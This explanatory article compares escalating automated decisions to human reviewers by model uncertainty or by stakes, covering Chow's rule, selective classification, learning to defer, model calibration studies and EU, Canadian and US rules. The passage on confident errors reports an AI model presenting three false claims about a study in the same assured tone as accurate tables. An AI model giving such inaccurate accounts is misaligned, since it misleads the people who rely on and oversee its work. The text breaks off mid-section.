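# Escalating automated decisions by stakes or by model uncertainty

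## What it means to escalate by doubt or by stakes

Escalating a case means sending it from an automated system to a person, before the system's decision takes effect or soon after. Banks escalate payments that may be fraudulent, and social media platforms escalate posts that may break their rules. A company that uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending email or paying bills) may have it stop for approval at certain steps. Someone has to decide in advance which cases a person will see. Escalating by doubt means picking the cases in which the system is least sure of its decision. Escalating by stakes means picking the cases in which a wrong decision would do the most harm, however sure the system is. The two can also be weighed together.

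### Why most cases never reach a person

The main reason is volume. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their content moderation decisions to users and to file each explanation in a public database run by the European Commission. In early September 2026, the database showed about 3.8 billion decisions for the preceding 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone had made 43% of them. Social Media Today, citing TikTok's own disclosure, reported that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators there. If the moderators had divided all 104 million removals equally, each would have had about 28,000 to check in six months, not counting the uploads that the software examined and left online.

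*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on content moderation, describes automation as necessary at the volume of content involved and human expertise as indispensable. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that an agent that never escalates spreads its errors across everything it handles, while one that always escalates saves nobody any work. It adds that each time an agent acts, it implicitly chooses not to ask. A system with no written escalation policy therefore still has one in practice. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, notes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how good the reviewers are.

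### What happens to an escalated case

The operator can hold the case until a reviewer has decided. *AI Assurance* (2026), on the testing of companies' AI systems, recommends this for outputs whose automated score falls below a set boundary. If the reviewer catches an error, the harm never occurs. However, holding cases delays everyone in the queue, including customers whose payments were in order.

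The operator can instead allow the case provisionally while a person reviews it. A post that users have reported may stay online during the review, and Facebook (2019) listed review time among the reasons people see harmful content.

The review can also come after the decision has taken effect, when the reviewer can only reverse it, compensate someone or correct the system. How useful this is depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and how easily anyone can undo the decision. A moderator can restore a deleted post in a minute, although its author has lost that day's readers. Money that a fraudster has withdrawn in cash is usually gone. *AI Assurance* also recommends periodically reviewing a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their scores. This sampling uses neither doubt nor stakes, and is meant to find the kinds of error that the scores miss.

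Instead of acting at once or asking a person, an automated system can take an intermediate step that requires less effort than human review. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for AI agents that can also have a proposed action verified, tried out in a sandbox (an isolated environment where nothing has real effects) or clarified with the user. Reviewers don't have to handle the cases that these steps resolve.

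### The terms in ordinary words

**Model doubt** is the system's own estimate of the chance that its decision is wrong. A mail-sorting program might estimate a 30% chance that it has misread a smudged postcode, but only a 0.01% chance for a printed label. Doubt depends on the decision being considered. If a post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules, the doubt about removing it is 10%, and the doubt about leaving it up is 90%. Much of an AI agent's doubt comes from its instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates two reasons for an agent to pause for a person: the action may have serious consequences, or the request may be ambiguous. If an agent is told to send a file to Maria and the firm employs two Marias, it may have an even chance of picking the wrong one, whatever the file contains.

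**Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 decisions a 5% chance of error. It is well calibrated on them if about 50 turn out wrong, and overconfident if 200 do. Measuring calibration requires many cases for which someone has later established the right answer. A system can also be well calibrated over its whole workload but badly calibrated on a small part of it, such as the few very large payments.

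**Stakes** are the size of the harm if the automated decision on a case is wrong, regardless of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrongly approving a €400,000 payment loses about ten thousand times as much as wrongly approving a €40 one. The harm isn't always financial. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts for human review partly by the harm they could lead to, online and offline, and by how quickly people are sharing them.

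**Expected loss** is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of losing €1,000 and a 10% chance of losing €100 both have an expected loss of €10. The European Union's AI Act also defines "risk" in terms of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

**Review capacity** is the number of cases, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle in a period. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases, at six minutes a case, can handle 600 a day. A rule that escalates 1% of cases sends them 100 a day if the system decides 10,000 cases daily, but 10,000 a day, far more than they can handle, if it decides a million. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts a percentage as an operating policy only if it comes with the expected number of human cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)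 recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds that load, the operator should slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers may keep approving cases they no longer examine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity.

Scarce review capacity also makes it harder to separate choosing cases from ranking them. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta has a queue for catching its own moderation mistakes, where each item gets a priority score and is reviewed only if capacity allows. An item ranked low enough in such a queue may never be reviewed, even though it is formally up for review.

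### Four kinds of case

Doubt and stakes do not always increase together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two actions by an AI agent, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. One is a read-only search that the agent can easily repeat, and the other is a transfer that nobody can reverse. A rule based only on doubt would escalate both or neither.

Crossing the two signals gives four kinds of case. The examples below are imaginary and concern an agent that handles a company's bills.

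| Kind of case | Example | Escalating by doubt | Escalating by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and trivial | A €12 receipt that could be for travel or for meals | Goes to a person | Goes through |
| Unsure and grave | A €300,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have just changed | Goes to a person | Goes to a person |
| Confident and trivial | The usual €12 telephone bill | Goes through | Goes through |
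| Confident and grave | A €300,000 invoice from a regular supplier, with every detail matching the records | Goes through | Goes to a person |

People disagree about what to do with the receipt and the regular supplier's invoice, but not about the telephone bill or the changed bank details. Two failures cause this disagreement.

Escalating by doubt can miss confident errors with grave results. Suppose that a fraudster changed a supplier's account number in a company's records some months ago. The invoice now matches the records, so the agent pays €300,000 to the fraudster with almost no doubt. Lowering the level of doubt at which the agent asks for help would do little good. A rule that sends every payment above a certain size to a person would at least have had someone review this one, though that person might not have noticed the fraud.

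The other failure is a queue filled with trivial doubtful cases. Suppose 500 unclear receipts and one unclear invoice for €300,000 arrive in a day, and the accountant has time for 60 items. A rule based on doubt alone gives no reason to open the invoice first. Meta has described a similar problem. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that users had reported, and often too much of it on posts that were low in severity or clearly within the rules. User reports filled that queue rather than model doubt, but both kinds of queue take reviewers' time away from more serious cases.

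Both failures count against using doubt as the only signal, but using stakes alone also has problems. Most large invoices from regular suppliers are genuine, so someone who checks them all will mostly be confirming correct decisions and may become careless by the time a false one arrives. Small errors, meanwhile, go through unchecked, and a fault that seems trivial in a single case may be serious when repeated. A €12 mistake that the agent makes 100,000 times costs €1.2 million.

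The four boxes are also a simplification, since doubt and stakes are both matters of degree and somebody has to choose where "unsure" and "grave" begin. Operators often use both signals. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system in which doubt helped decide whether a person would see a post and stakes helped decide how soon. The system might remove a post by itself when it was nearly certain of a violation. When it was less certain, it ranked the post for human review, taking into account the severity of the harm and how far the post was spreading.

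### Routing cases and classing systems

Laws and government rules also classify automated decisions by potential harm, but they usually classify whole systems. An authority or a provider classifies a system by its purpose, normally before it goes into use. An escalation policy routes individual cases, perhaps thousands a day, by what each case contains.

The AI Act sorts systems into classes. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a use listed in the act's Annex III. Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's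 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the form of human involvement matters only as evidence that an exemption applies. The rules for Annex III systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The Government of Canada grades its own systems in a comparable way. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that assigns a whole project one of four impact levels, based partly on how long the effects of its decisions last and whether they are reversible. The level determines, among other things, how much people must be involved in the decisions.

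A system's risk class is a poor guide to the stakes of any one case. The AI Act classes a credit-scoring system as high-risk whether the application is for a €300 phone or a mortgage. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists email spam filters among the many applications that present no particular risk, but a spam filter may discard a hospital's notice of a surgery date. From here on, "stakes" refers to the single case.

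### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of escalating by doubt want people to review the cases the system is most likely to get wrong, because reviewers will find the most errors there. Supporters of escalating by stakes want people to review the cases where an error would do the most harm, because a system's confidence doesn't reliably rule out its worst mistakes. Others would combine the two and have people review the cases with the highest expected loss, because reviewers' time is scarce and the harm they can prevent depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

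All three will normally agree on the telephone bill and the changed bank details. For the other two kinds of case, the answer under expected loss depends on what else is in the queue. A person sees the regular supplier's €300,000 invoice if the small remaining chance of error, multiplied by that amount, gives a larger expected loss than the other cases waiting.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems responsibly, lists when to call in a person and which cases to put first among the questions that remain open. The three positions divide over several more particular ones:

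- Is a system's stated confidence reliable enough to route by, above all in the rare cases where an error would be grave?
- With the same number of reviewer hours, which rule prevents the most harm?
- Can anyone forecast the stakes of a case before routing it, or do they become clear only after the damage?
- Does a fixed limit, such as an amount above which a person must approve, do better than a rule that weighs each case, once people learn where the limit lies?
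- When an alarm follows the severity of a case, as it does for hospital patients, what do frequent alarms do to the staff who must answer them?
- Whose losses count: those of the organisation that runs the system, or also those of the customers, patients and taxpayers it decides about?
- Do reviewers in fact catch the errors in the costly cases that reach them?
- By what measure should an operator judge the policy, if the number of errors that reviewers correct leaves out how much each one mattered?

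## The case for escalating when the model is unsure

The main reason to send reviewers the cases the model is least sure about is that checking a correct decision prevents no harm. Uncertainty is also convenient to use because the system can score it for every decision, including decisions on kinds of case that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. This approach counts every error equally, so nobody has to settle whether wrongly refusing a loan is worse than wrongly granting one.

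### Where the errors are

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea on checking answers to questions. JEV, a commercial AI model, picks the better of two answers, or judges whether the evidence supports an answer, and gives a probability for each possible verdict. Over 4,850 items, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when its confidence was 1. Its confidence was below 0.9 on 23% of the items, which contained about 64% of its errors. A reviewer would find errors in roughly 32% of those items, compared with 5% of the rest.

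Li and colleagues then passed the doubtful items to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that costs 277 times as much per judgment. With a threshold fixed in advance, JEV escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs of answers. The two models together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Because the second judge was a model rather than a person, the result is evidence that uncertainty identifies the right cases to escalate, but not that people would have decided them well.

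*Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are without access to the model's inner workings. (Language models are the programs behind chatbots.) In a calculation for a financial analysis tool, reviewing the less confident half of the answers covered 83% of the errors, compared with about 50% for a random half. The saving was smaller for a target of 95% accuracy, which still required reviewing 78% or 79% of the answers, compared with all of them under random selection.

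Giving every error the same weight can disadvantage some users. If a model is less confident about requests in some languages, those requests are escalated more often under a single threshold, and *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that people who speak those languages may wait longer as a result.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow gave the argument its mathematical form while studying machines that read printed characters. When poor printing made a character hard to identify, a machine could reject it instead of guessing. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated this choice as a problem of minimising expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

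The rule takes two lines to derive. Let *p* be the chance that the automated decision on a case is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Letting the decision stand costs *p* × *E* on average, and a review costs *R*. The review is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *E* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / *E*.

If a review costs €2 and an error €40, the operator should refer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. If a review costs €10, the threshold rises to 25%. When there are only two possible answers and the system picks the more likely one, the chance of error can't exceed 50%, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

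For most cases a rough estimate of *p* is enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no decision with a cost ratio of 0.2. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. The decision is therefore the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

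The same ordering works for an operator who has a fixed number of reviewers but no price for a review. Swapping a reviewed case for an unreviewed one with a higher chance of error raises the expected number of errors caught. Once no such swap remains, the reviewers have the most doubtful cases, and reviewing any other set of that size would not be expected to catch more errors.

Chow also showed that an operator can work out the error rate from the share of cases the system refers at each threshold. A case exactly at a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong, so referring 100 more such cases removes about five errors. Adding up these changes across thresholds gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers. All of this depends on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study using remote-sensing images, found that Chow's rule does not give the best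 trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that using a separate threshold for each class works better.

### Automating as much as an error limit allows

Selective classification is a form of escalating when the model is unsure. It suits the many operators who can't say how much harm an error does but can say how many errors they will tolerate. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener laid its foundations in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017, measuring a network's confidence by the highest probability it gives to any answer.

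The method uses two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is simply their error rate if every error counts as one. Demanding more confidence normally lowers both. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The results of Li and colleagues supply three points on the curve for JEV:

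| Verdicts that JEV decides alone | Coverage | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 11.5% |
| Confidence of 0.9 or more | 77% | 5.3% |
| Confidence of 1 | 48% | 2.2% |

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) explains that operators usually fix an error budget, such as 5%, and look for the highest coverage within it. At 5%, JEV could decide slightly fewer than 77% of the cases.

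*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes explicit that the curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks cases. Rescaling all the scores together leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't change which cases enter a queue of fixed length. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates errors in ranking from other reasons a system falls short of the ideal curve, such as a model that is a poor fit for the task.

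Choosing the threshold from a small sample is risky too. Li and colleagues found that with about 100 labelled examples, picking the threshold that looked best had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing the threshold by a cautious lower bound on accuracy instead cut that chance to about 5%.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule represents the reviewer only as a penalty for escalating. Real reviewers make mistakes, often on different cases from the model. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with learning to defer, the first framework to take the expert's own decision into account.

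Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for cases where an error is equally bad whether the model or the expert makes it. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case, so it needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy as well as the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model's reading of a blurred X-ray is given a 70% chance of being right, and radiologists are right about 60% of such images. The model should decide. If its reading of another image is given a 95% chance, but a radiologist who knows the patient's history would be right 99% of the time, the radiologist should decide.

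The model can also learn to complement the expert. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone on both groups is likely to fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

This requires records of experts' decisions, which are expensive to collect. Standard training consults every expert on every example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consulted at most one expert per example and matched the usual accuracy with under 40% of the consultations. The available experts may also change from day to day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared its method with a plain rule that deferred to a random available expert whenever confidence fell below 0.5.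 On an image-labelling task with simulated experts, the new method chose substantially more accurate experts for the images it deferred. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose skill changes over time.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that set. A reviewer may not meet this condition, because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for others. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right on 98% of the items where JEV was certain, but on only 70% of those where JEV's confidence was below 0.6. It still did better than JEV, which was right on 55% of those low-confidence items.

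### When errors differ in cost

The argument so far assumes that all errors are equally serious. Chow's threshold uses a single *E* for every error, and an error budget of 5% counts all mistakes equally. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that researchers often set the cost of every wrong prediction to 1.

This invented example shows what happens when costs differ a thousandfold. A company's system handles 10,000 payments a day, and each review costs €2.

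| Payments | Number | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, doubtful | 600 | 10% | €40 | 60 | €2,400 |
| Small, confident | 9,300 | 0.5% | €40 | 46.5 | €1,860 |
| Large, confident | 100 | 0.2% | €40,000 | 0.2 | €8,000 |

With a 5% threshold, which is correct for the small payments, reviewers check only the 600 doubtful small payments, and all the large ones go through unreviewed. If the reviewers catch every error, the error rate falls from 1.07% to 0.47%, and the company avoids €2,400 of losses for €1,200 of work. Reviewing the 100 large payments instead would cost €200 and avoid €8,000 of losses, but the error rate would still round to 1.07%.

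Someone who tunes the threshold for accuracy will therefore choose the queue of small payments. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the system assigns higher confidence to the large payments than to any small one. The company would have to review all 10,000 to reach the large ones.

Defenders of confidence rules can reasonably reply that different errors should have different thresholds. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for this, since it minimised expected loss using weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. Yu and colleagues give the example of river water that may be too warm for salmon. If missing a dangerous day is as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm is as bad as three, the operator should refer a "safe" verdict when its chance of error passes 1%, but a "dangerous" verdict only above 33.3%. In the payments example, the threshold would be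 5% for small payments and 0.005% for large ones, so all 100 large payments would reach a reviewer.

The reply is mathematically sound, and with a separate threshold for every amount it becomes the expected-loss rule. However, it gives up one attraction of escalating by doubt, because somebody must now say how bad each kind of error is. It also needs the doubt score to be accurate at very low probabilities. A threshold of 0.005% means one error in 20,000. To be 95% confident that large payments scored below that threshold go wrong no more often than that, the company would have to see about 60,000 of them without an error, which would take 600 days at 100 payments a day.

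### Confident errors in financial documents

Low doubt scores on costly decisions are easy to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading language models the work of a junior financial analyst, using invented company reports, credit memos and committee minutes. A typical task is to check whether a fund may add to an investment, which requires finding the mandate in force that day, the clause that limits concentration and the fund's current value. In practice, a person would then sign the result and be responsible for it.

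Each model answered 41 questions three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers 90 or higher, and 21 of them were wrong. A rule that referred answers rated below 90 to a person would have referred none of them. The same rule would have referred 26 of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including 8 of its 13 errors.

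These counts come from an automatic grader that marked some correct answers wrong, for example because of their date format. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, 72% of the wrong answers from all six models had a confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%.

The losses in that experiment were hypothetical, but Sánchez also met the problem in practice. While helping with the paper in September 2026, Fable 5 presented accurate tables and three false claims about the study in much the same tone. Sánchez found the false claims by noticing inconsistencies and checking the source documents.

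### How well current models' confidence tracks their errors

If a model is poorly calibrated, its confidence scores are too high or too low, so any escalation threshold calculated from costs will be wrong too. The ranking of cases by confidence can also be wrong. If a model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, even sending a fixed number of its least confident cases to review works no better than choosing cases at random.

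A model's estimates of its chances of success can be far off on average but still partly right about which tasks it is more likely to complete. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62% and it settled 10%, but more often than not it had given higher chances to the ones it settled. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested newer models on guessing who had written a text and found large differences between companies. The table compares these results with those of Sánchez for answers rated 90 or more, when the folder held only the relevant documents.

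| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
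| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

On the authorship task, Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.4% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek's model. A confidence threshold that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, so an operator who changes models has to set it again.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are more confident in their correct decisions than in their wrong ones. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well models spot false, unsupported or contradictory statements in AI-written text. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. For five cheaper models that choose from a fixed list of verdicts, a correct decision had higher confidence than a wrong one in 67% to 73% of random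 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among these five, the set of test questions accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%, so good calibration on one kind of work is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

On some tasks, a model's confidence doesn't help predict whether it is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authors' ages, and the stated confidence of five of them was no useful guide to whether they were correct. Li and colleagues had a similar result when JEV judged prose without a reference text. Its average confidence was 0.91 but its accuracy was 53.5%, and it was no less confident when wrong than when right. JEV also made more high-confidence errors when the worse answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, its error rate was 7.9% in those cases,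 compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. This is a serious weakness where people try to deceive the system, as in payment fraud.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable its stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions by the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), no model was well calibrated overall, but GPT-5.2's highest confidence ratings were off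 by less than one percentage point.

Operators can find out which situation applies by first testing the model on their own cases. Li and colleagues did this with 100 labelled examples from each of two new, harder kinds of work, on which JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. With thresholds set from these examples, the two models together matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but JEV had to refer 74% of the cases to GPT-6. A person in GPT-6's place would still have had to judge most of the cases.

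## The case for escalating when an error would be costly

A company escalates by stakes when it requires a signature on every large payment. A developer does the same when it makes an AI agent ask for approval before deleting a folder, regardless of the agent's confidence.

### What counts as stakes

A sum of money is the easiest measure of harm, but it captures only part of it.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
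|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Money or goods at risk | A €40 refund | A €40,000 refund |
| Reach | How many people the error affects | A wrong date in an email to one customer | The same email to 50,000 customers |
| Severity | The kind of harm to each person | A missed newsletter | A missed cancer referral |
| Reversibility | How fully and cheaply someone can undo the decision | A file in the recycle bin | A file erased along with its backups |
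| Vulnerability | How badly the error hurts this particular person | A late €600 benefit payment to someone with savings | The same delay for someone who needs it for rent |

Reversibility affects how much the other dimensions matter. Suppose a company pays the wrong account. Let *u* be the chance that it gets the money back, *C* the cost of doing so and *L* the loss if it fails. The stakes are then

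*u* × *C* + (1 − *u*) × *L*.

If the company pays a regular supplier €40,000 twice, it might have a 95% chance of recovering the money for €50 of staff time, which puts the stakes at about €2,050. If it pays the €40,000 to a fraudster, it might have a 10% chance of recovering the money for €500, which puts the stakes at about €36,050, or about 18 times as high for the same amount.

When a choice is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to choose differently later also has a value of its own. Xiang Li (2026) draws on this result, from the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Metis AI*, an essay on computer tasks that resist automation. Suppose that deleting an old archive would save a company €1,000 in storage, but there is a 0.3% chance that a court will ask for the files this month, and not having them would cost €200,000. Deleting now is worth €1,000 − €600 = €400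 on average, so an agent that compares only "delete" with "keep for good" will delete. Waiting a month, and deleting only if no request has come, might reduce the saving to €920, but would be worth 99.7% of that on average, or about €917.

The archive example shows why an agent should wait, for instance by asking a person, before taking an irreversible step that looks profitable. It doesn't support Li's stronger conclusion that maximising expected value is the wrong method for irreversible choices, because ordinary expected-value arithmetic gives the right answer once waiting is among the options.

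Vulnerability is the hardest dimension to use because a benefits file may not show that a claimant is about to lose their home, and collecting health or family details to find out creates a privacy problem.

### Four reasons to route by stakes

Much of the information about stakes is already in the case. A payment instruction contains an amount and an account number, an email has a list of recipients, and a command either deletes a file or only opens it. Ordinary software can check these facts without using the model's estimate of its own reliability. An operator who changes models has to reset a confidence threshold, but the amount on an invoice does not depend on which model handles it. Some stakes have to be forecast, such as the harm from a post that might spread.

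Rules based on stakes are also easy to audit and explain. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment over €10,000 to an account it has never paid before. An auditor can list those payments from the bank statements and look for an approval for each one. The company can tell a supplier why a payment is waiting, and a new employee can apply the rule on the first day. To audit a rule based on model uncertainty, an auditor would need the model's score at the time and evidence that such scores were well calibrated. One drawback of a simple limit is that people who know it can arrange their payments to stay under it.

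Third, a stakes rule still works when the model is confidently wrong. In one part of Sánchez's test, a confidence threshold of 90 would have missed every error by GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that escalates every investment above a certain size does not depend on the model's confidence score.

If a model's confidence doesn't predict its errors, and nothing else does either, the best estimate of the chance of error is the same for every case. The expected loss on a case is *q* × *E*, where *q* is that chance and *E* is the harm an error would do, so ranking cases by expected loss is the same as ranking them by *E*. Escalating by stakes alone is therefore the best policy in this situation, just as escalating by uncertainty alone is best when all errors would do equal harm. Escalating by stakes also limits the worst single loss. If reviewers have time for 50 cases, take the 50 with the highest stakes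 and catch every error in them, no error that gets through can do more harm than an error in the case ranked 51st.

The argument is especially strong for fraud. Li cites Dalvi and colleagues (2004), who explain that programs that detect spam or fraud get worse after release because opponents learn to get around them. A fraudster can study which invoices a model accepts with confidence and forge one to match. Disguising the amount is harder, because the fraudster wants the money. Any single theft below the escalation limit is also small, although a fraudster may try many of them.

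The last reason applies even if the machine is accurate. Li uses the term "accountability anchoring" for tasks in which a particular person must bear legal, professional or financial responsibility for the outcome, even if the task is trivial for a computer. For example, a physician and an algorithm may produce the same diagnosis, but only the physician who signs it has taken responsibility for it. Li also gives the example of planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. More data would not settle what matters most to the patient.

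This is a good reason to make someone responsible, but a weaker reason to have that person review each case. A manager can be responsible for an automated system as a whole, just as a building's owner is responsible for a lift without watching every trip. Accountability also doesn't help decide which cases to review when reviewers are short of time. If a physician has to sign every diagnosis, the hospital needs enough physicians to examine each one. Otherwise patients can blame the physician who signed, but that physician won't really have made the decision.

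### Laws that tie human review to effects

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protection depends on how a decision affects a person. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

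Article 22 applies to individual decisions rather than whole systems, regardless of the system's confidence. It doesn't require a person to check every decision allowed under its exceptions beforehand, and the review may come only after someone asks for it. Which decisions get reviewed therefore depends largely on the people affected, and those who don't know about the decision, or can't face a dispute, may get no review. An organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human signature. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement, and links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

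In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped that change. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), from June, included the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. It also stated that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it.

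The changes were not yet law in late November 2026. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. On 19 November a coalition was still urging legislators not to weaken data protection, in a statement published by the French human rights organisation LDH as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

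Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a questionnaire that gives each project as a whole an impact level from I to IV. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV. Every decision in a level III project therefore gets a human decision-maker, even when little is at stake.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classifies a federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For these uses, the memorandum requires agencies to provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, to give the people affected a chance to have a human review the decision.

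California's privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 for "significant decisions", such as those on loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

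These rules each define a category of cases, but none ranks the cases within it. A lender with few reviewers still has to choose which files get the most attention.

### What users want an agent to ask about

Many agents act for one person, who can also review the agent's actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied which actions such users want to approve. The agent in the study was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, where it can search files, run commands and send messages. The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, all of whom had used ChatGPT but none of whom had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

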